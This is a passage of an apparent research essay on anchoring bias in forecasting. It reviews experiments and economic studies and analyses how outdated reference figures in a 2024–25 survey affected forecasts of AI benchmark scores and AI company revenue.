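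The researchers wrote a fake paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products on shopping websites. Its main result appeared in an animated chart. The 54 reviewers in the control group saw the animation, which ended with customer ratings up by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The other 54 saw a version frozen on its first frame, where the improvement was only 0.02 points. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page, and invited them to revise their reviews. All 108 participants were doctoral students or PhD holders who had recently published in computer science or a related field, and none guessed what the trial was about.

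Reviewers who first saw the frozen chart showed no measurable anchoring, which would have left their revised scores lower than the control group's. If the two groups scored alike, a randomly chosen control score would have about a 50% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen revised score. The chance was 50% for the paper's overall score and 49% for its evaluation score, the category that the chart was meant to affect.

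The average scores allow a rough calculation of the anchoring index, with the reviewers' first scores as the anchor.

| Score | First score, frozen chart | Revised score | Control group | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 | 0.25 |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 | −0.08 |

On the evaluation score, the reviewers closed the whole gap and slightly overshot. On the overall score, a quarter of the original gap remained (an index of 0.25), which is fairly close to the 0.36 for the wheel of fortune. With groups this small, an index of 0.25 is compatible with either no anchoring or a good deal of it.

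The trial had little chance of detecting anchoring in the overall score. If no reviewer had changed anything, the revised scores would have been the same as the first scores. Comparing the first scores with the control group's gave a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so even a complete refusal to revise would have counted as a null result. The evaluation score was a better test, because the same comparison gave a p-value of 0.0096.

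Liu and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of 0.25 points in the overall score, but they assumed the spread of scores seen at a real conference, and their own reviewers disagreed much more. Their preregistered analysis would have compared only the average overall scores. They instead used a method based on ranks, because a step from 5 to 6 need not mean the same as a step from 8 to 9, and they added the evaluation score. These changes are reasonable and don't seem to have produced the null result, since the difference in average overall scores was also small.

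Less confident reviewers may have anchored more. Among the 41 reviewers in each group who felt at least fairly confident, the revised and control scores both averaged 6.00. Among the 13 in each group who felt less sure, the revised scores averaged 5.62 and the control scores 6.15. This fits the finding that people anchor more when they know less, but 13 people per group are too few to show much. Liu and colleagues treat it as an idea for further research.

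Real reviewers may also have motives that the trial left out. They have put their names to a judgement that colleagues can see, so backing down can be embarrassing. The same is true of forecasters on a public platform, but not of those who answer an anonymous survey.

### Are some people more prone to anchoring?

If some forecasters were reliably more prone to anchoring than others, survey organisers could identify them with a short test and give their answers less weight. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, checked whether such a test is possible. They gathered more than 50,000 anchored estimates from earlier research, including 41 studies in which each of the 9,825 participants answered at least two anchoring questions. If susceptibility is a stable trait, someone who stays close to the anchor when estimating the length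 of the Rio Grande should also do so when estimating the number of babies born each day in the United States.

How strongly a person anchored on one question barely predicted how strongly they anchored on another. The average correlation between questions was 0.126, so anchoring on one question explains less than 2% of the variation in anchoring on another. With a correlation that low, a test would need about 17 questions to reach the usual minimum standard of reliability, but the typical study had six.

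A few studies produced reliable scores for susceptibility to anchoring, but Röseler and colleagues concluded that these scores mostly measured something else. When all the anchors in a study are too high, for instance, a person who tends to give large numbers will look susceptible every time. The highest correlation, 0.933, came from an experiment in which people priced three hotels at once after seeing the same anchor.

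These results undermine claims that intelligent or open-minded people anchor less, because scores of individual susceptibility are too unreliable to correlate dependably with anything else. People may still differ in how susceptible they are. Susceptibility might change from day to day or depend on the topic, or the usual questions might be too crude to detect it. None of the data came from experts, so we don't know whether superforecasters, for instance, are less susceptible than other people. Their accuracy record doesn't settle this, because a person can forecast well for many reasons and still anchor on the numbers they see.

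### Which experts are most like an AI forecaster?

The dice study is the most famous, but it tells us the least about AI surveys, because their reference numbers aren't random.

Estate agents are a better comparison when the score on the form is current, because a current score, like a listing price, is relevant evidence. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give it. The indices of 41% and 67% show that experts can give such a number a lot of weight without noticing, but they don't show that experts give it too much.

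The software companies are a closer comparison for an out-of-date score. The work that went into an old system is a true figure, and it misleads only because the new project is different. Experts who saw that figure while preparing a paid estimate shifted their estimates much less than laboratory results would suggest. However, a company can break a project down into tasks and add up the hours. Forecasters can't do that for next year's best score on a mathematics benchmark, so they may have less to check the old number against.

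The peer reviewers are the closest match for anchoring proper, because they had seen the correct chart and knew that their first score rested on a faulty one. A forecaster is in a similar position when they see last year's record alongside the current one and understand why the old figure no longer applies. The reviewers' results suggest an index between 0 and 0.25, well below the figures from the estate-agent and dice studies, although a trial of this size can't rule out a stronger pull.

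## When is leaning on an old figure a mistake, and do professional forecasters make it?

Unlike the number on a wheel of fortune, an old benchmark score or revenue figure should usually have some weight in an estimate, because it is evidence about the present. A forecaster makes a mistake only if she gives it too much weight, so we need some idea of the right amount.

### How much weight does an old figure deserve?

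Suppose a large poll put a party's support at 40% some months ago, and a small poll this morning puts it at 52%. The small poll has a standard error of 6 points, which is roughly how far such polls typically miss. We can treat the large poll as exact for the day it was taken, but support has moved since then, typically by 3 points a month in either direction. If the errors and movements follow bell curves, and each month's movement is independent of the last, the best estimate of today's support is a weighted average of the two polls:

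weight on the old figure = E² / (E² + t × M²)

Here E is the standard error of the new evidence, t is the age of the old figure in months, and M is the typical monthly movement. After one month the weight on the old figure is 36 / (36 + 9), or 0.8, and the best estimate is 42.4%. After a year the weight is 0.25, and the best estimate is 49%.

| Age of the old figure | Weight if support moves 3 points a month | Weight if it moves 6 points a month |
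|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 months | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 12 months | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Doubling the speed at which a quantity changes has the same effect as making the old figure four times as old. A habit that works well for quantities that change slowly can therefore lead to large errors for fast-changing ones.

A record score on a benchmark can only rise, so the forecaster should add the gain she would expect since the old score was set, then average the result with her newer evidence. If she leaves out that gain, her forecast will usually be too low, whatever weights she uses.

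Once a forecaster has an exact current figure, measured under the same rules, E is zero and she should give the old figure no weight in estimating the present level. The old figure can still help her estimate how fast the level is changing. If the record was 40% a year ago and is 60% today, it rose by 20 points in a year, and she may reasonably raise her forecast because of that, whereas anchoring on the 40% would lower it. In an experiment the two effects could cancel, so finding no overall shift wouldn't prove that nobody anchored.

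### Pass-through for a growing quantity

Revenue tends to grow by multiplication. Someone forecasting a company's revenue in effect decides where it stands now and multiplies by the growth she expects. If an old value influences her starting point, we can describe that point as a blend of the old value and the current one. In logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, her forecast is:

log forecast = p log(old value) + (1 − p) log(current value) + log(expected growth)

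The letter p stands for pass-through, the share of an error in the reference number that reappears in the forecast. In an invented example, a company has annual revenue of $40 billion, but a survey form still gives the old figure of $10 billion. Forecasters expect revenue to triple over the next year.

| Pass-through (p) | Starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 billion | $120 billion |
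| 0.5 | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| 1 | $10 billion | $30 billion |

The form understates revenue by a factor of four. With a pass-through of 1, the forecast is also too low by a factor of four, and the company already earns more than the forecast for next year. With a pass-through of 0.5, the forecast is too low by a factor of two, which is half the error on a logarithmic scale because 2 × 2 = 4.

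We can't work out p from one person's answer unless we know what growth she expects. A forecaster who knows that revenue is $40 billion, but expects it to grow by only half, will also answer $60 billion. Random assignment gets around this. If half the respondents see $10 billion and half see $40 billion, the two groups should expect the same growth on average, so it drops out of the comparison:

p = log(median forecast under the new figure / median forecast under the old figure) / log(new figure / old figure)

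With medians of $120 billion and $60 billion, p is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. This is Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring index calculated on logarithms.

The result also depends on how people project. Suppose a respondent believes the $10 billion figure and projects by adding a fixed amount, $80 billion. She answers $90 billion, while someone who knew the current figure and added the same amount would answer $120 billion. Her pass-through is log(120/90) / log 4, or about 0.21, even though she doesn't know the figure is out of date. A low pass-through is therefore weak evidence that respondents knew the current value, including in AI surveys that printed outdated figures.

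### Why percentage scores need log-odds

The formula doesn't work for benchmark scores, because a score of 60% can't double. A gain of a few points can also represent a lot of progress near the top of the scale. Going from 80% to 94% removes more than two-thirds of the remaining failures, while going from 40% to 54% removes less than a quarter.

Odds deal with both problems. A score of 80% means four tasks solved for every one failed, so the odds are 4. A score of 94% has odds of about 16, and 98.5% has odds of about 64. Odds can keep growing without limit while the score stays below 100%. The log-odds are the logarithm of this ratio, and the formula becomes:

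log-odds of forecast = p × log-odds of old score + (1 − p) × log-odds of current score + expected gain in log-odds

Suppose the old score is 80%, the current score is 94%, and forecasters expect the odds to quadruple again. An informed forecaster answers 98.5%. One who believes the old score is current answers 94%. Her starting odds and her forecast odds are both too low by a factor of four, so the pass-through is 1. In percentage points, her starting score is 14 points too low and her forecast only about 4.5, which would look like a pass-through of about 0.3. Old scores close to 100% can therefore distort forecasts more than the percentage-point errors suggest.

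The same adjustment changes the result for the forecaster who knew that the record was 60%, saw an old 40% on the form, and answered 73% instead of the 80% he would otherwise have given. His anchoring index was 0.18, because the index for a single anchor divides his 7-point shift by the 40 points between the anchor and his unanchored answer. Pass-through divides the shift by the 20-point error in the starting figure, which gives 0.35, or 0.48 if both are measured in log-odds. Anyone comparing results across studies has to check which measure the researchers used.

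Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers have to adjust those scores slightly, for instance by adding half a task to both the solved and the failed counts. If some tasks have wrong answer keys, the real ceiling is below 100%, and the scale should end there.

### Which data would separate the two errors?

A pass-through of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone starts halfway between the two revenue figures and answers $60 billion. It could also come from a group in which half believe the old figure and answer $30 billion, while the other half know the current one and answer $120 billion. Both groups have the same average on a logarithmic scale. Everyone in the first group may be anchoring, but nobody in the second is, because the half who answered $30 billion made a baseline error instead. Publishing the individual answers as well as the median would help to tell the groups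 apart.

Researchers would learn more by asking respondents what they think the present value is. Suppose two people forecast revenue of $60 billion. One who thinks it is now $20 billion has tripled a wrong baseline, while one who thinks it is now $40 billion has either anchored on the old figure or expects slow growth. Distinguishing those last two explanations requires the experiment described earlier, in which everyone knows the current figure and only a random half also see the old one. Researchers should ask about the present value only after collecting the forecast, or ask only some of the respondents, because their answer could become a new anchor.

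Economic forecasting lacks this random assignment, but last month's figure is public, and the professionals who forecast the next one almost certainly know it. If they still lean on it too heavily, a baseline error is unlikely to be the reason.

### Economic releases and last month's figure

*Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices* (Campbell and Sharpe, 2009) tests whether forecasts of monthly economic releases are too close to previous months' values. It uses the average forecasts from surveys by the firm Money Market Services, covering releases such as retail sales, consumer confidence and US employment from the early 1990s to 2006.

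Their model treats each forecast as a weighted average of an unbiased prediction and the recent value. Suppose consumer confidence was 100 last month, and an unbiased prediction for this month is 110. Forecasters who put 40% of the weight on last month's figure will answer 106. The actual figure will be 110 on average, so the change from last month will tend to be larger than they forecast. The expected surprise (actual minus forecast) is 4, and the forecast change is 6. If surprises are regularly about two-thirds as large as the forecast change, we can infer that forecasters put about 40% of the weight on last month's figure.

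The unbiased prediction already gives last month's figure the weight it deserves as evidence, so the 40% is excess weight.

In the 2007 working paper, Campbell and Sharpe estimated the relationship for ten series. With last month's value as the anchor, surprises went in the expected direction for all ten, and six results were significant at the 1% level. An average of the past three months fitted some forecasts better. When Campbell and Sharpe used the better-fitting anchor for each series, they found significant bias in eight of the ten. The excess weight on the anchor was about 40% for consumer confidence and 20% for retail sales.

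One of the two exceptions was core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. Forecasters predicted a monthly rate of exactly 0.2% in 117 of 176 months, so there was little variation to study.

The working paper describes the typical excess weight on earlier figures as "on the order of 30 percent". That seems a little high, since five of the eight significant estimates imply between 12% and 23%, and Campbell and Sharpe dropped the figure from their introduction three months later. Most of what forecasters got wrong was hard to predict, and the bias explained only around 11% of the variation in surprises on average, although it explained 25% for retail sales.

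Campbell and Sharpe tested whether something other than anchoring could produce the pattern. If forecasters were just too cautious in general, the forecast would predict the surprise and last month's value would add nothing. But both predicted it, with coefficients nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as the anchoring model implies. For consumer confidence, they were 0.76 on the forecast and −0.74 on last month's value. The bias also remained when Campbell and Sharpe left out forecasts that followed an unusually large monthly change.

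Bond traders seem to have known about this bias. Campbell and Sharpe split each surprise into the part that anchoring predicted and the remainder, and measured how government bond yields changed from five minutes before each release to ten minutes after. An unpredictable surprise of typical size in consumer confidence moved the two-year yield by 1.69 hundredths of a percentage point, while a predictable one of the same size moved it by 0.19 hundredths, which was indistinguishable from zero. The traders had years of monthly forecasts and results to learn the bias from, whereas someone reading a forecast of AI progress rarely has a comparable record.

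This may not be anchoring, even though everyone knew last month's figure. In a later draft, Campbell and Sharpe point out that biased forecasts don't prove forecasters irrational, because their incentives may favour staying close to what everybody already knows. The forecasts are also averages, and an average can show a pattern that the individual forecasts don't.

Anchoring is also hard to identify in economic forecasts because last month's figure is both an old figure and the latest news. Retail sales tend to fall back after a jump, so a forecaster who stays close to last month's jump may be anchoring or may be giving too much weight to the newest data. In an AI survey that shows an outdated score, the second explanation doesn't apply to anyone who follows the field, because the score isn't news to them. An excess weight of 20% or 30% in economic forecasts is therefore only a rough guide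 to how much such a score would influence AI forecasts.

### Earnings forecasts and the industry norm

Cen, Hilary and Wei (2013), in *The Role of Anchoring Bias in the Equity Market*, looked for anchoring among stock analysts. The anchor they mainly studied was the median forecast of earnings per share among companies in the same industry, not an old figure. A company's earnings per share depend on how many shares it has issued, so you can learn very little about how well two companies are doing by comparing theirs.

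To see whether this anchor was plausible, Cen and colleagues interviewed six analysts from leading investment banks, according to the 2010 draft of their paper. They asked about two imaginary companies that were identical except for their number of shares. One had 100,000 shares earning $0.10 each, and the other had 1,000 shares earning $10 each, so both earned $10,000 in total. The industry median was about $1.50 per share. Five of the six analysts thought the company earning $0.10 per share was more likely to double its earnings, and the same five thought the company earning $10 per share was more likely to see its earnings halve. The sample is tiny, but those five were wrong, because the number of shares doesn't affect how likely a company's earnings are to double or halve.

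The main analysis used forecasts for US companies from 1983 to 2005, averaging about 2,700 stocks a month. Analysts were too optimistic about companies whose forecast earnings per share were below the industry median, and too pessimistic about those above it. A typical difference in a company's position relative to the median changed the forecast error by only about 7% of its average. The effect was stronger when the industry median had been stable over the previous two years. It seemed weaker among analysts at large brokers, although this was only marginally significant.

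Stock splits provide a more direct test. When a company splits each share in two, its earnings per share halve, but its business doesn't change. Cen and colleagues compared companies that split their shares with similar companies that didn't. After the splits, analysts raised their forecasts more for the companies that had split, and on average those forecasts became more over-optimistic. Managers choose when to split, and analysts may read a split as a sign of confidence, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. But if the splits had merely revealed good news, the extra optimism should have proved justified.

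Cen and colleagues also found that analysts and investors anchored on a company's most recently announced earnings, which is closer to our question. This effect appears weaker than anchoring on the industry median. A trading strategy that bet against anchoring on the median earned 0.76% a month after adjusting for risk, while a similar strategy based on the latest announced earnings earned 0.21%. The comparison is indirect because these returns reflect the beliefs of investors as well as analysts. Still, it suggests that forecasters can lean on what is normal for similar cases at least as much as on a case's own history.

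### Do forecasters revise too little or too much?

A forecaster's own previous forecast is another old figure. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, introduced a widely used test of whether forecasters move far enough from it. They take each revision (the new forecast minus the previous one) and each error (the actual outcome minus the new forecast), then estimate how well revisions predict errors:

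forecast error = constant + b × forecast revision + noise

If forecasters use all the available information properly, b is zero, because nothing they already know should help predict their errors. A positive b means they under-react. Suppose that when they raise an inflation forecast from 2% to 3%, inflation averages 3.5%. The average error is half as large as the revision, so b is 0.5. They moved 1 point when they should have moved 1.5, which amounts to leaving a third of the weight on the old forecast. In general, the weight on the old forecast is b / (1 + b). A negative b means they over-react, so outcomes tend to fall below forecasts they have raised.

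Coibion and Gorodnichenko found under-reaction in average forecasts, in data from the United States and other countries. *Information Rigidity* cites their estimate of a six-to-seven-month delay in a US survey of professional forecasters, and another team's estimate of four months for a similar European survey. If these delays are the average time between updates, a six-month delay means that about half the forecasters don't update in a given quarter.

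However, a group's average forecast can move too little after news even when nobody in the group anchors. If half the forecasters hear the news and respond correctly, and the other half don't hear it, the average moves only half as far as it should. The forecasters who missed the news have made a baseline error.

The same can happen when everyone is paying attention. Suppose forecasters previously expected inflation of 2%, but it is heading for 4%. Each of them sees different, unreliable evidence, some of it pointing to 2% and some to 6%, with an average of 4%. Because the evidence is noisy, each forecaster sensibly gives it and the old forecast equal weight, and the average forecast is 3%. Averaging cancels most of the noise in their evidence but doesn't remove the caution that the noise required of each forecaster, so the average is too close to the old forecast, although no individual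 made a mistake. Coibion and Gorodnichenko favoured explanations of this kind, concluding in a passage quoted in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* that their results are "unlikely to be driven by departures from rationality".

To find out whether individuals are biased, we need to run the test on individual forecasts. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, did this for 22 series of US forecasts, including growth, unemployment and interest rates. The forecasts were for about a year ahead and came from two long-running surveys, each with around 40 forecasters at a time. The average forecasts mostly under-reacted, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko had found, but individual forecasters mostly over-reacted. When a forecaster raised a forecast, the outcome was usually below the new figure.

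Individual forecasters can over-react to news while their average forecast under-reacts. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters respond to news about 50% more strongly than they should. In the inflation example, a forecaster whose evidence points to 6% should move from 2% to 4%, but she moves to 5%. The average forecast still rises only to 3.5%, short of 4%, because each forecaster reacts too strongly to her own evidence and not at all to what the others have seen.

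These results make it hard to argue that professionals generally cling to their own earlier forecasts, but economists still disagree about individuals. Jeff Fuhrer, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined responses from one of the same surveys, along with a European survey and a survey of US consumers, and concluded that individuals significantly under-react. He reports that their expectations seem to anchor on a long-run average or some other salient number. According to Bordalo and colleagues, he also argues that a forecaster who is far from the average forecast tends to move back towards it later. Such revisions may have more to do with other people's forecasts than with news about the economy.

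Bordalo and colleagues also found exceptions to the general pattern of over-reaction, with individuals under-reacting when they forecast short-term interest rates. They report that over-reaction was weaker for quantities whose changes tend to last. AI capabilities rarely go backwards, so there is some reason to expect less over-reaction in forecasts of them, although results for interest rates and unemployment are weak evidence about benchmark scores.

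The test also assumes that people report what they believe, and professionals may have reasons not to. In *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, Jiang and Chen found that earnings analysts on average give too much weight to their private information, especially when their forecast is more favourable than the consensus. They sometimes give it too little weight when their forecast is less favourable. Analysts also strayed further from the best weights when they had more to gain or less to lose from it. Anchoring would not obviously produce that pattern, and Jiang and Chen conclude that incentives matter more than psychological bias.

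In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turen (2024) found that the professional inflation forecasters in a survey leave a forecast unchanged for a while and then revise it by a large amount. They argue that a published forecast can therefore differ from what the forecaster believes at the time. Someone who repeats last quarter's number may have changed her mind slightly and not thought it worth a revision.

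### Small revisions can be a good sign

Small revisions can be a sign of accurate forecasting rather than anchoring. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found in *Small steps to accuracy* that accurate forecasters tend to update in small, frequent steps. Their evidence comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where people estimate the probabilities of world events and revise them as news comes in.

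*Small steps to accuracy* used data from a four-year tournament with more than 400,000 predictions. Its abstract separates how often people updated, how far they moved each time, and how often they merely confirmed their existing forecast. Step size alone doesn't show whether someone looks stuck on an old figure. Someone who makes ten revisions of 2 percentage points can move from 40% to 60%, while someone who makes one such revision and then keeps confirming it stays near 40%. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who tended to update their forecasts rather than confirm them were more likely to improve over time.

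An experiment within the research gives some evidence that people can learn this. Researchers randomly assigned about half of the forecasters to an hour of training. They report in Scientific American that the trained group then made smaller, more frequent updates and forecast more accurately than the control group. The training helped, but it could have improved accuracy in ways other than making the updates smaller.

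Revising a forecast in small steps works when news arrives gradually, but not when there is a sudden jump. At the end of 2024, the FrontierMath record rose within weeks from 2% of the problems to about a quarter. A forecaster who raised her estimate of the current record by only 2 points after the new result was announced would have been ignoring the evidence.

A better sign of anchoring is a run of revisions in the same direction. If forecasters take full account of new information each time, one upward revision shouldn't make another more likely. Campbell and Sharpe cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found in 1987 that successive revisions to forecasts of economic growth tended to go in the same direction. He concluded that forecasters "hold on to their prior view too long".

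Even this sign can mislead on a single question. Suppose a forecaster gives a volcano a 12% chance of erupting by the end of the year. She should lower that figure by about one percentage point after each month without an eruption, so all her revisions may be small and downward. She isn't anchoring on the 12%, because in the few years when the volcano does erupt, one large upward revision offsets the small downward ones. Researchers therefore need many questions, or many forecasters facing unrelated news, to treat a run of small revisions as evidence of anchoring. This is harder with repeated surveys about AI, because one surprising model release can change the answers to dozens of questions at once.

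## What happened when AI forecasters were given outdated scores?

OpenAI's surprising release of its o3 model came about three weeks into the 2024–25 survey by Binksmith and colleagues. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 421 respondents could skip any question.

Several reference numbers on the form were out of date or came from tests whose rules differed from those later used to resolve the questions. Nobody planned this, so the survey has no control group. But we know what respondents saw, what they predicted and what happened, which is rare in AI forecasting.

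According to Epoch AI, the respondents were fairly junior and expected rapid progress. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so general scepticism about AI is unlikely to explain any forecasts that turned out too low.

The table shows the figures the organisers supplied, the median forecasts for the end of 2025, and the outcomes. Where a figure changed after o3, both versions appear.

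| Question | Figure supplied | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems. A system scores 0 if it does no better than the starting code and 1 if it matches an expert's reference solution, so scores above 1 are possible. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and OSWorld tests everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

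Some of the outcomes are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. The Cybench result, 32 of 39 tasks, comes from Anthropic's version, which leaves out one of the 40 tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. They were furthest off for Cybench and revenue, the two questions where the organisers had supplied a figure that was too low.

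### How much could the old figures explain?

The form gave a Cybench score of 35%, but o1 had already scored 45%, a difference of four tasks. To estimate the largest error the old figure could have caused, we can assume a pass-through of 1, meaning that every respondent took 35% as the current score and would have forecast the same gain in log-odds if the form had said 45%.

A score of 35% has odds of 0.54 and the median forecast of 62% has odds of 1.63, so respondents expected the odds to triple. If they had started from 45%, tripling the odds from 0.82 to about 2.48 would have given a forecast of 71%, still below the actual score of 82%. The old figure therefore explains at most 9 of the 20 points by which the median fell short, or about two-fifths of the miss in log-odds. The rest came from expecting too little progress, since the odds rose more than fivefold from 45%.

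OSWorld provides a rough check because its printed record of 24.5% has no known error. The median forecast was still 12.6 points too low. In log-odds, that miss is nearly the same size as what remains of the Cybench miss after the correction. Respondents may have underestimated progress on both benchmarks by a similar amount, and the old figure may have added to the error on Cybench. The July changes to OSWorld make this comparison less reliable.

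Alongside the AI record, the organisers printed human results on the form, such as 72.4% for students on OSWorld and 1.27 for the best set of expert attempts on RE-Bench. On both benchmarks, the median forecast was about three-quarters of the way from the AI record to the human result. Some respondents may have started from the human score and worked down.

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some thought the Cybench tasks looked hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier progress. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI doesn't attribute the underestimate on Cybench to the outdated score, and the respondents' reasons would have kept forecasts low even if the form had shown 45%.

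The organisers listed revenue of $3.6 billion for OpenAI as of August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic by the end of the year, and $100 million for xAI as of November, for a total of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI's later estimates for the end of 2024 are about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, or $6.4 billion together. The organisers' total was too low mainly because the OpenAI figure was about four months old.

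The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the supplied total. Applying the same multiple to the actual starting figure of $6.4 billion gives about $21.8 billion, still well below the outcome of $30.4 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated total accounts for at most 48% of the error. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 during 2025, so most respondents would have forecast too low even if they had known the correct starting figure.

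Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in another way. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, a little less than the $21.8 billion above, evidently because the median respondent expected slightly more than a tripling.

A pass-through of 1 is an upper bound only if a newer figure would not have changed the growth rate forecasters expected. That seems reasonable for revenue, because OpenAI's revenue grew at a similar rate before and after August 2024. It rose from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a pace that would multiply revenue by about 3.4 in a year. It then rose to $5.5 billion by the end of 2024, a pace that would multiply it by about 3.6 in a year.

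The old baseline probably had a smaller effect than the upper bound, because the organisers had printed the date beside the OpenAI figure. A careful respondent could have noticed that the forecast period was 16 months, not 12, and avoided treating the August figure as if it described December. Revenue had grown by a factor of 2.25 in the eight months to August. At the same rate, OpenAI would reach about $18 billion after another 16 months, which is more than the median forecast for all three companies.

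The organisers also mentioned that OpenAI projected revenue of $11.6 billion for the whole of 2025. A forecaster could reach $16 billion without using the $4.7 billion figure by starting from that projection, adding a few billion for the other companies and allowing for growth during the year. We can't tell how many forecasters did this.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, has described on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, how she probably got her answer. She recalls forecasting about $17 billion, which she first blamed on misreading the question as asking for the whole year's revenue. She then realised that she "must have" multiplied the baseline from the form by whatever growth she thought appropriate, so the misreading wouldn't have mattered. The same multiple applied to $6.4 billion would have given about $23 billion. Cotra was reconstructing her reasoning a year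 later, but her account is consistent with a baseline error and doesn't require her to have anchored on a number she knew was old.

Epoch AI also considered whether other respondents had misread the question. Of the 317 who answered, 33 explained their revenue forecasts. Nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two clearly meant revenue for the full year, while the other 22 explanations were too vague to classify. This makes a widespread misreading unlikely, though the sample is small.

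Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue and 70% of those for Cybench contained it, the two lowest shares among the survey's seven numerical questions. The share was about 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. An old baseline could produce the low shares, because people who don't know that their starting figure is wrong have no reason to widen their range. Underestimating growth would have the same effect.

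### When the forecasts were too high

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified suggest that starting from an outdated score does not necessarily make forecasts too low. Epoch AI reports that some respondents reasoned from an early score of 55%, even though AI systems had since done better. The median forecast was still 88%, about 7 points above the outcome. The best score under the survey's rules rose to 62% in December 2024. If every respondent had started from 55%, applying the same gain in log-odds to 62% would have raised the median forecast to 91%, even further above the outcome.

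However, many respondents probably saw a figure that was too high. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues later excluded that score because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem and their question allowed only one. A respondent who saw 71.7% and forecast 88% expected the odds to rise by a factor of about 2.9. The same rise from 62% would have given about 83%, close to the outcome of 80.9%.

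The inflated score could therefore explain most of the overshoot if the people who saw it account for the median, which they may well do. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 forecast before o3 and 275 after it. But the respondents also had other reasons for high forecasts. Some thought AI companies would train their models specifically for this benchmark, and others expected scores to climb quickly towards 90%, roughly where they thought progress would stop.

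A question about public opinion better illustrates forecasters moving too far from a reference number. The organisers asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll. The form included recent results, which averaged about 0.4%. The median forecast was 2%, but the outcome was 0.625%. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a round number such as 1% or 2% without much thought.

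### FrontierMath before and after o3

The form changed most on FrontierMath, where the record score it showed rose from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was "around 30%" too low before o3 was announced and "around 10%" too high afterwards. These must be percentage points, at least for the earlier group, because Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% was already above that group's median. The medians were therefore roughly 11% before the announcement and 51% after it.

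The announcement changed much more than the number on the form, so comparing the medians under the low and high anchors doesn't measure anchoring. The medians differ by 40 points and the anchors by 22, so that comparison would give an anchoring index of 1.8, or a pass-through of about 0.8 in log-odds.

Respondents in the later group had just learned that one new model could raise the record on a very hard benchmark by more than 20 points. This was evidence of how fast AI was progressing as well as how capable it already was, so a sensible forecaster would have raised her forecast even if the organisers had never printed a score.

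The announcement of o3 may itself have done much to raise forecasts. The printed record for RE-Bench moved only from 0.60 to 0.61, yet Binksmith and colleagues report that forecasts after the announcement were generally higher. A more careful analysis could compare the rise on questions where the printed figure changed with the rise on questions where it didn't. But o3's results were more relevant to mathematics than to some other benchmarks, so we would expect forecasts to rise by different amounts anyway.

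The two groups also consisted of different people, and nobody assigned them to a date. Those who joined after a widely publicised release may have followed AI less closely than those who answered in the first week, or may have been more impressed by o3. We would learn more if the same people forecast twice, although they might anchor on their own first answer.

Later respondents were generally more accurate. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project ranked eighth among those who forecast before o3 but 41st overall, so 33 of the 40 people ahead of him had forecast after it. We would expect this if the release contained useful information, but the rankings don't show whether the 2% on the earlier form kept anyone's forecast too low. To find that out, the organisers would have had to show some of the later respondents the old 2% as well.

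The 24% was a poor baseline because Epoch AI's tests decided the question, and o3's best score in them was 18.7%. If respondents had expected the same gain in log-odds from 18.7%, the later median would have been about 43% instead of 51%, and very close to the outcome of 40.7%.

Epoch AI instead attributes the overshoot to a slight overreaction to o3. Both explanations could be partly right, and the medians are too approximate to distinguish between them. OpenAI and Epoch AI also may not have tested identical systems in the same way.

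The supplied figure and the forecast were both too low for Cybench and revenue, and both too high for FrontierMath after o3 and probably for SWE-bench Verified. Errors in the supplied figures therefore probably carried over into the forecasts. But starting from a wrong figure would be enough to produce this pattern, so the survey provides little evidence that people stayed close to figures they knew were wrong.

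### A record that doubled while the survey was open

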